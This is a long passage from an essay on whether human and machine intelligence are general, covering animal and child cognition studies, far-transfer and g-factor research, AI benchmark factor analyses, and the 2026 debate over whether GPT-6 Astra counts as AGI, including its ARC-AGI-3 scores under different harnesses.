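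The most detailed objections come from a commenter called cfoster0, who accepts that people can gradually make sense of the world but denies that this requires a special property. The threshold for Turing completeness is extremely low, as Rule 110 shows, and computers passed it decades ago, but that did not make them good at thinking. Most of their improvement since then has come from better algorithms, more memory and more accumulated knowledge.

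In reply, Ruthenis distinguishes the ability to build new models from the ability to plan with them, and says general intelligence requires both. If you had forgotten everything about tic-tac-toe, but were told the rules and given an hour to think, you would probably win easily against a machine that makes random moves, because you could work out from the rules alone that the center square is valuable. Ruthenis believes other animals have to learn such things from experience.

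cfoster0 thinks this example mostly shows the value of language. An animal cannot learn the rules of a game from a description, however good it is at planning. On this account, the behavior of other animals was once as mysterious to people as to any other species. People came to understand it because language let them pool their observations and pass them on, and each generation started with better concepts and tools. Ruthenis answers that a species could not make use of language and culture without general intelligence in the first place. cfoster0 sees no evidence for this extra ingredient and prefers the simpler explanation.

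What the two of them discuss seems to support the simpler explanation better. Ruthenis describes something people can do but gives little reason to think it comes from one all-or-nothing mechanism. In 2023, Ruthenis also believed that language models lacked this mechanism, partly because they had made no scientific breakthroughs. AI has since produced results such as the 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, so either some AI systems now have the mechanism or a mind can make important discoveries without it.

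### What an ASI could understand

If Deutsch is right, an ASI could surpass people only in speed, memory and knowledge, and people could eventually understand whatever it discovered. He told Pinker that no computer program could be more than an AGI, since nothing can exceed the abilities of a universal machine. But a universal machine starts with almost no knowledge, and Deutsch and Pinker both expect the pace of experiments to limit how quickly an AI can acquire more.

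"Eventually" could be a long time. A mind a million times faster than a human one would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. People would not have to repeat all of it, because an explanation is usually much shorter than the search that led to it. But some explanations might still be too long for anyone to follow in a lifetime without the brain enhancement Deutsch has in mind.

If cognitive closure is real, an ASI that forms concepts differently from humans might understand things that no unaided person could, which would make it a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. People might still benefit from its theories, just as passengers can fly without understanding aerodynamics, and they might even be able to check its calculations line by line. People alive today might find it hard to tell a theory that human minds can't grasp from one that takes 2,700 years to explain, but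 a shorter explanation or a longer life could help only with the second.

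## Evidence from animals, experts and learning experiments

To study how wide a range of tasks people can learn, researchers have compared people with machines and other animals. They have also trained people in one skill to see whether their other skills improve.

### What people find easy and hard

A four-year-old can easily walk across a cluttered room, which robots could not do for decades, yet computers were already playing strong chess in the 1980s. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general, explain it by evolution. Moving around was essential for survival, so people evolved to do it so well that they don't notice how difficult it is. Chess was not essential, so it feels hard even though it is simpler for a computer.

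Moravec's paradox is good evidence that brains contain specialized equipment and that people misjudge how difficult tasks are. It is weaker evidence about which tasks people can learn, since millions of people have learned chess without any inherited equipment for it.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never learn chess well. Many consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player of all time, but he is much weaker than the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

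That is true, but it concerns how well people do a task, not the breadth of tasks they can do. Carlsen can also hold a conversation in two languages, which a chess program cannot. Still, breadth would mean little if people were very bad at most of what they could learn, so anyone who counts the tasks people can learn has to decide how well they must do them. For example, nobody can play chess if the standard is the best possible play, but nearly everyone can learn to if the standard is beating a beginner.

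Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, the use of echoes to locate objects, which bats do far better than people. Some blind people have learned to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Much of the gap between bats and people comes from differences in ears and voices rather than in the ability to learn. People have also built sonar, which gives them the information in a form they can use.

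### The case for specialized mental modules

Evolutionary psychologists have a more general reason to expect specialization. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that natural selection has no foresight, so it could shape human minds only for problems that our hunter-gatherer ancestors met repeatedly, such as finding food, avoiding predators and choosing a mate. They expect the mind to contain many specialized mechanisms, or modules, because a mechanism built for one job can do it without the compromises needed to do others.

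Vervet monkeys illustrate the advantage. They have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. A single call meaning "danger" would be less useful, because the monkeys would not know what to do.

Cosmides and Tooby go further and argue that a mind with *only* general-purpose mechanisms could not have evolved at all. They give three reasons:

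- **There is no general standard of success.** Learning by trial and error requires knowing what counts as an error, and this differs between areas of life. Avoiding sex with close relatives helps a person's genes to spread, but refusing to help those relatives does the opposite.
- **One lifetime is too short to learn some facts.** Whether a kind of behavior leads to more descendants may become apparent only over many generations.
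- **There are too many possibilities.** Somebody who had ten options at each of 20 steps would have 10²⁰ sequences to choose from, and would starve before comparing them.

These objections are strong against a completely blank mind but much weaker against a general learner with some inborn goals and preferences. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes several ways evolution could guide such a learner. For example, human babies prefer to look at faces, and many young animals pay attention to whatever their mothers are handling. These young animals can then start with the foods and tools that kept an adult alive, rather than considering every possible one.

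Burkart and colleagues also warn that a learned skill can look like an inborn module. For example, solving an equation becomes fast and automatic with enough practice. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not.

A mechanism can also have a specialized function but work on an open-ended range of inputs. Cosmides and Tooby list the immune system among the body's specialized organs, yet it can make antibodies against artificial chemicals that our ancestors never encountered. Language is similar, because a person can shout "leopard", "fire" or "gas leak" and can invent a word for a new danger. *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, a philosophical critique of the argument for modules, tentatively suggests that several related selection pressures acting together could produce fairly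 general mechanisms. It adds that in many cases there may be no firm line between specialized and general mechanisms.

Cosmides and Tooby accept that human minds can solve problems they did not evolve to solve, but regard this as a side effect. A side effect can still be very large, and for the question of whether human intelligence is general, the range of problems people can solve matters more than why the ability evolved.

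### Aircraft, submarines and space probes

The usual argument for calling human intelligence general is that it can solve an extremely wide range of problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence could cause human extinction, make this argument in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles deep, but neither could survive in the other's place. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed themselves, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

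People have sent probes to other planets, even though humans did not evolve an instinct for calculating orbits on the savanna. Other primates, despite being close relatives of humans, do nothing comparable.

Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much a mind can learn, not how much it knows, though they do not claim that people can learn everything. They compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can also reach places she has never visited, avoid traffic or plan the streets of another town. They think humans learn more like Beth than mice do, but admit that nobody has a mature theory of how this works.

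The comparison with other primates is convincing evidence that the range of human abilities extends well beyond the tasks humans evolved to do. It does not show that this range is close to the maximum, because a list of human achievements leaves out everything people cannot do.

It also leaves open whether an aircraft is an achievement of individual intelligence or of accumulated knowledge. No individual could build an airliner from raw materials, and most people could not explain how one works. *Homo sapiens* existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a powered aircraft. Brains changed too little in the last few thousand of those years to explain why people became able to build one, but the knowledge each generation inherited grew enough to explain it.

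### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

If people owe their breadth to what they learn from others, small children should be unusually good at social learning before anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

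Ten of the tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what they were trying to do.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
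| Locating a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. If people simply had more all-purpose intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both. Herrmann and colleagues interpret the result as support for their "cultural intelligence hypothesis", which holds that children have an early, specialized talent for learning from other people and use it to acquire language, tools and mathematics. If so, the broad abilities of adults grow out of a fairly specific one.

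The averages make the contrast look cleaner than it is. The copying task had only three trials but determined a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead over the chimpanzees drops from 38 points to 20. The tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, in which each participant had one chance to use the stick. Without that task, the children lead by about five points. They did better than both ape species on the other three cause-and-effect tasks. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that people may have a special ability to understand hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts.

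The children's ages also complicate the comparison with apes. Toddlers' brains keep growing for years, so maturation rather than culture could explain part of older children's advantage over apes in physical reasoning. Measuring how much would require raising children without a culture, which would be unethical.

Other studies support the importance of social learning. Wobber and colleagues (2014) found that children and apes differ more in how their social skills develop than in how their physical skills do. Haun and colleagues (2014) let two-year-olds and apes work out one way to solve a problem, then showed them several peers using another. The children switched about half the time, and the apes almost never did. The children switched much more often when their peers were still watching, so they were partly trying to fit in. Copying others to fit in could still help a culture survive,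 since a child who copies before understanding why can pick up techniques that took generations to develop.

There is also some evidence that social learning and individual problem-solving evolve together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where their living conditions were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. If being good at learning from others also makes an animal better at learning alone, a "social" ability can help with problems that aren't social.

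In a later study, *The lemur baseline*, three species of lemur did as well as apes and monkeys on the social tasks, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. Either lemurs are surprisingly sophisticated, or some of the tasks measure simple habits such as looking where others look. The children's advantage is still large, but this result makes it less clear what the advantage consists of.

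### Whether training in one skill improves others

If a mind has one general ability, we might expect practice to improve it, as running improves stamina. Psychologists call it *near transfer* when practice helps with similar tasks, as when learning to drive one car helps with driving another. In *far transfer*, practice helps with loosely related tasks, as it would if learning chess made a child better at reading.

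Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but people who already do well on such tests may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. To find out whether chess causes the difference, researchers have to teach it to some children and compare them with others.

The choice of comparison group is crucial. A passive control group carries on as usual. An active control group gets a different new activity, so both groups have the excitement of something new and expect to improve. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of many such experiments with children and young adolescents. The table gives the average benefit on tests of other skills, in standard deviations.

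| Training | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Chess | 0.34 (all studies) | 0.10 (one study) |

A benefit of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a benefit of 0.03 to the 51st. For music and working memory training, the results with active control groups are statistically compatible with no benefit. The chess result is less certain because almost none of the studies had an active control group. Working memory training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control group.

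In *Cognitive Training* (2022), Gobet and Sala report a larger analysis that also includes adults and video games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections. It fell to 0.00 when they used only studies with active control groups and adjusted for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. They found no sign that any type of training worked better than the others.

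*The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites an analysis in which the benefits of memory training did not depend on the type of control group. But the paper also describes evidence for far transfer as practically nonexistent, so disagreement about control groups hardly affects the conclusion.

These results are evidence against the idea that any demanding activity strengthens a general mental ability. A chess master's skill consists largely of familiarity with tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help with playing the violin. Human expertise is therefore narrow, even if a person could become an expert in any of a wide range of things.

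The experiments do not show that this range is also narrow. A year of chess may not prepare a child for Latin, but the child could have spent that year learning Latin instead. Far-transfer studies test whether training increases a general ability to learn, which a person could have even if training did not increase it. Skills that form part of many tasks are also useful far beyond the lessons in which people learn them. Nurses, accountants and electricians all have to read, for example. This fits the theory that Sala and Gobet favor, in which transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common. It also suggests that cultures make people more general by inventing widely useful skills, such as writing and arithmetic.

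### What the g factor measures

The g factor is a statistical summary of how people's scores on different mental tests go together. Suppose a large group of people take three tests. The correlation, which is 0 for unrelated scores and 1 for scores that rise and fall together perfectly, is:

- 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic
- 0.48 between vocabulary and puzzles
- 0.42 between arithmetic and puzzles

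A single hidden factor could account for all three figures. If it correlates 0.8 with vocabulary, 0.7 with arithmetic and 0.6 with puzzles, multiplying these correlations in pairs gives 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Squaring the factor's correlation with each test gives the share of the differences in scores that it explains, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for puzzles, or about 50% on average. In real test results, g typically explains around 40%.

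One factor can fit many sets of three correlations, so this example alone would prove little. Psychologists have much better evidence from hundreds of datasets with many more tests, but a good fit does not show that a single thing in the brain causes the correlations. Burkart and colleagues mention a rival model in which mental abilities start out independent and help each other develop. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes explanations of arithmetic easier to follow.

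g describes differences among people, so a population with identical abilities would have no g factor, however intelligent they were. If everyone's score on every test rose by 50 points, the correlations between tests would stay the same. An ability that all people shared equally would therefore contribute nothing to g, even if it were the main reason that humans, unlike chimpanzees, build aircraft.

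A population can also show a strong general factor even if none of its members is general. Calculators with chips of different speeds would show a very strong factor across addition, multiplication and division, but they could only do arithmetic. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* states that g is a feature of a population and not a measure of how general any one member is. This also applies to similar factors in the test scores of AI systems.

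### Looking for g in other animals

Burkart and colleagues review evidence that some other animals have g, which suggests that g is not what makes human abilities so broad. In mice, one factor generally explains 30% to 40% of the differences in performance across tasks such as navigating mazes and telling smells apart. This factor is related to attention and working memory, as it is in people. A study of 99 chimpanzees, using most of the tasks from Herrmann and colleagues' tests, also found a general factor. An earlier analysis of 106 chimpanzees and 105 children did not find one in either group.

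The percentages for mice can be misleading, even though they sound close to the human figure. In a set of five completely unrelated tasks, each task accounts for 20% of the total variation, so even a meaningless "factor" would explain that much. If every pair of those tasks had a correlation of only 0.185, the main factor would explain about 35%. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier and colleagues (2020) found an average correlation of 0.185 across 555 correlations from animal studies, which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. Small samples and badly designed tasks could make correlations look weaker than they are, but on present evidence g seems less pronounced in other animals than in people.

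Other studies compare whole species. Burkart and colleagues call the resulting factor capital *G* to distinguish it from *g*, because either could exist without the other. In one analysis of 62 primate species, *G* explained 65% of the variation in measures such as tool use, social learning and the invention of new behavior. Species with larger brains tended to score higher.

These comparisons are closer to the question of what makes humans different, because they use species averages rather than differences between individuals of one species. They suggest that primate species differ in something fairly general, and humans might have much more of it. But the analyses covered only nonhuman primates. When Herrmann and colleagues included humans, the difference between humans and other primates was concentrated in social tasks. Studies that tested individuals from several ape and monkey species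 together also found no general factor.

The writer Kevin Kelly, whose argument The New Atlantis discusses approvingly, doubts that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Dogs, for example, do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, according to Herrmann and colleagues. No single ranking of species can therefore hold for every task, but some species may still do better than others on average. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make a more basic objection to Burkart and colleagues in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*. They call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and deny that patterns in test scores show how minds work or evolved.

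Burkart and colleagues think that the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine specialized modules with general learning, in proportions that vary between species. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. It also means that having some general intelligence doesn't set humans apart, because mice may have some too.

### One person or a whole culture

Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. If they are right, the intelligence needed to design aircraft belongs partly to a society with writing, tools and specialists. But culture is not enough by itself, since a chimpanzee raised among people does not become an engineer. A human baby born into a society without writing could become a pilot if raised elsewhere. Individual humans have an unusual capacity to learn what others know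 and add to it, and their cultures provide most of what they learn.

Definitions that require AI to reach "human level" rarely specify which of these is the standard. If general intelligence belongs to individuals, the natural comparison is with one person, and the AI's ability to learn matters most. That standard would have been much the same 20,000 years ago, because a baby born then could probably have learned to read if taught. But one person without tools or teachers is a low standard, because such a person could not do long division or design a submarine.

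If general intelligence belongs to the culture rather than the individual, human level is a much higher standard. An AI that matched one educated adult in every respect could not build a space probe alone, because no single person can. To match the culture, it would have to do the work of whole professions, which is close to the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. Human level would also rise as the culture's knowledge and tools improved.

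Most tests of AGI compare the system with an educated adult. Such an adult has spent a decade or more learning what other people discovered, so the tests measure a mixture of individual ability and knowledge inherited from others. The mixture is different for a language model, which has learned from far more text than anyone could read. When it outscores a graduate on a history exam, part of its advantage is that it has absorbed more of this inherited knowledge. A fairer comparison of how well they learn would give both a subject that nobody has written about yet, with the same teacher and the same notes, though it would not measure how useful each is on subjects that are already well documented.

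## Uneven abilities and the claim that AGI has arrived

An educated adult who can solve hard equations can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, but AI systems often lack this balance. In the ten-ability test, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. Such uneven, or "jagged", abilities make it hard to say whether an AI is below, at or above human level, and they explain much of the disagreement over whether AGI arrived in 2026.

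### The ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence

Many people picture AI progress as a ladder, with narrow AI near the bottom, human-level AGI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model. It assumes that a single scale can rank all minds by intelligence, at least roughly. Progress along the scale need not be steady, but even a forecast of exponential growth needs such a scale to have a single quantity to plot against time.

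The ladder puts a chess program below people, although it beats them at chess, because people can do so much more. It is harder to place a system that can do many things, some far better than any person and others worse than a child. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls these "savant" systems and includes chatbots such as ChatGPT among them.

Schneider uses "strict AGI" for AI that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A chatbot with superhuman skills would have to become worse at some things to qualify. Schneider therefore thinks superintelligence could arrive without any strict AGI before it, and that people who expect a humanlike machine to come first might be caught off guard.

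Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a version of the ladder in which an AI could be at human level overall if its strengths made up for its weaknesses. On that version, AIs could reach the same level in different ways, as hikers can take different paths to three-quarters of the way up a mountain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Their main reason is that any overall score depends on arbitrary weights. Testers would have to list the kinds of tasks and decide how much each one counts, and equally reasonable choices would give different totals. Suppose an AI scores 95 for mathematics and 25 for memory, while a person scores 45 and 85. With equal weights, the person leads 65 to 60. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, the AI leads 67 to 61.

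Some comparisons still hold under almost any weights. A system that is better at everything ranks higher whatever the weights, and a person ranks higher than a chess program unless chess counts for nearly everything. Testers can also avoid weights by setting a minimum for each ability, although they still have to choose the abilities. The objection is strongest for mixed cases, such as today's AI systems.

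Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" and warn against concluding too much from a single failure. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by changing it in ways that people cannot see. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs respond consistently to features of the images that people don't notice, which counts against critics' claim that these errors prove the programs understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A high score on one test, such as an IQ test, also does not show that an AI has broad abilities.

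The comparison with illusions works well for isolated errors but less well for a missing ability that many tasks require, such as long-term memory.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They also expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI systems are built differently from brains. But a difference in design doesn't necessarily leave people with an advantage, since calculators are nothing like brains and outperform them at every kind of arithmetic.

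### A common factor in AI test scores

The choice of weights matters most when abilities vary independently. If the models that do best on one test also do best on most others, almost any weighting will rank them in a similar order.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a pattern by treating language models like people taking a set of mental tests. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, as AI researchers call standard tests. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with results on all five of these:

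- MMLU (general knowledge)
- GSM8K (school arithmetic problems)
- MATH (competition mathematics)
- HumanEval (programming)
- GPQA Diamond (advanced science)

He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. This one factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than the g factor typically explains in people. The five tests had almost equal weights in it.

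Part of the explanation is that newer models are better at everything, just as older children are taller and better at reading. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the factor's share fell to 77%. He also cites an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a common factor explained about 66%.

The "rise and fall" in Krakauer's title refers to changes over time in how much of the variation among models the factor explained. It explained 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the next six months. He thinks the share fell because companies began to specialize their models instead of all building them the same way.

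Each of these figures comes from only seven models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to remove any real connection between tests, the largest factor still explained more than about 58% in one shuffle out of 20. The factor explained clearly more than that in both periods, but part of the drop from 92% to 77% could be due to chance. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and scores close to the maximum have less room to vary together.

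Krakauer also examined the scores that remained after removing the common factor. Most of their correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But his method would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. Once the common factor is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own general level on one test must be below it on another. With five equally weighted tests, this alone would give an average of about −0.25. The specific pairings are more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

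A strong common factor does not rule out savant systems. Like the g factor in people, it only describes differences between the test-takers. A test on which every model scores zero, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did for memory storage, would not affect the factor. A single score may therefore rank language models quite well against one another but be a poor guide to how they compare with people.

### Merging many tests into one scale

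The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

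A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score about 73%, and one 30 points above it about 95%.

The models don't all have to take the same tests. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. This is useful because developers stop using old tests once models get nearly everything right. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale.

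Epoch AI's index partly addresses the objection about arbitrary weights, because the data determine how much each test affects a model's position. But Epoch AI still has to choose the tests. If most of them involve mathematics and programming, "capability" will mostly mean being good at those. Two models with opposite strengths can also get the same score. And the scale has no "human level" unless people take enough of the same tests to be placed on it.

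### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

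Brockman was also vague about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected OpenAI to cross most people's threshold for AGI with its previous model, with Astra or with the next one.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more definite. On September 6 he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra and promised 400,000 more chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

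Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI". He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang did not mention this test in September. An analyst told her that Astra could pass it in theory, but that this is hypothetical until somebody builds such a company.

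According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly has one, since OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips. This doesn't make his claim false, but Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if the people who set it profit from a particular verdict.

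Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They would count success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a movie, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Forrester objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The objection is fair for the screenplay, which hardly any educated adult could write, but not for laughing at the right moments.

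The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI by the standard of a well-educated adult. His example was an AI that moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify but needed three hours of supervision. But he had used the earlier GPT-5.6, so his experience is not evidence about Astra.

Before Astra came out, some academics had already claimed that AI was at human level. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued this in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (2026). They held that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor a humanlike mind.

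In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. They accept that AI has solved open problems in mathematics, but dispute whether such successes show that a system could also cope with the varied and unfamiliar situations that people handle.

The AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or test, and that no test is generally accepted. It therefore assessed Astra against many tests that researchers had proposed, including Marcus and Brundage's list. Some comparisons had to rely on older GPT models, including the one for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

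Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI can operate a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal. The tests are not equally hard, so a lower percentage does not necessarily mean a weaker ability, and these scores are not enough to conclude that Astra is a savant system.

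The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of Astra's release, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. It scores an AI by comparing the number of actions the AI needs with the number that people needed.

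Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

The difference comes from what the model retains between moves. The software gives the model the current state of the game and prompts it for an action, and the model reasons privately before answering. The standard software carries forward only any notes the model writes. The adapted software also keeps the private reasoning and condenses the record during long games.

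OpenAI had studied this effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model had to work out the game again before every action. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

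Astra's results fit this explanation. With the standard software, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With preserved reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. At the highest setting, preserving the reasoning also cut the cost of the test from $26,098 to $17,332, presumably because Astra repeated less work.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for relying on the higher score. A "harness" is the software around a model. ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard software puts models from all companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapted software shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

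The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. Even 62.7% may not be below human level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, although that figure is for the public games and Astra's scores are for a set that ARC Prize does not publish.

With preserved reasoning, Astra at its highest setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way. It calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. The test also doesn't show whether Astra could learn a job over several months, which would require it to remember much more than its reasoning in one game.

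### Different verdicts on the same model

The table applies six definitions of AGI to the public evidence about Astra.

| Definition | Evidence | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth at any level of performance (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | It can attempt mathematics, programming, computer use and unfamiliar games | Yes |
| Schneider's "strict AGI": behaves like a normal human on cognitive tasks | It is far better than a normal human at mathematics | No |
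| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI": median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Few direct comparisons with skilled adults | Untested |
| *A Definition of AGI*: full marks in ten abilities | No official score | Untested |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Scores on samples of computer work | Untested |
| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | Matches or beats people at learning one kind of game | Untested for most skills |

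Astra fails Schneider's definition partly because it is too capable, which is a strange reason to deny that it is generally intelligent. Strict AGI works better as a description of humanlike AI than as a minimum standard.

Long-term memory could decide the result of the ten-ability test. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said it doesn't matter whether an AI stores memories in its internal settings or writes them in a "scratchpad", as long as it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of workarounds that hide a missing ability. Two examiners who agree about everything Astra does could therefore still give it different scores for memory.

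The economic definition requires evidence that Astra is better than the people who do computer tasks for a living. Completing 72.6% of a set of such tasks does not show this.

Financial markets roughly indicate what investors expect. Halperin argues that if investors expected AI to greatly increase economic growth, interest rates after inflation would rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. He cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds have tended to fall slightly around major model releases. But investors could be wrong, and AI might become better than people at most work years before businesses make full use of it.

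The table does not apply to the newer models released since September. Further testing could change some "untested" verdicts to a yes or a no, but people would still have to decide which definition to use.

### Speed of learning instead of breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) in place of AGI. SAI can learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills. It does not have to be good at everything at once, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to do best.

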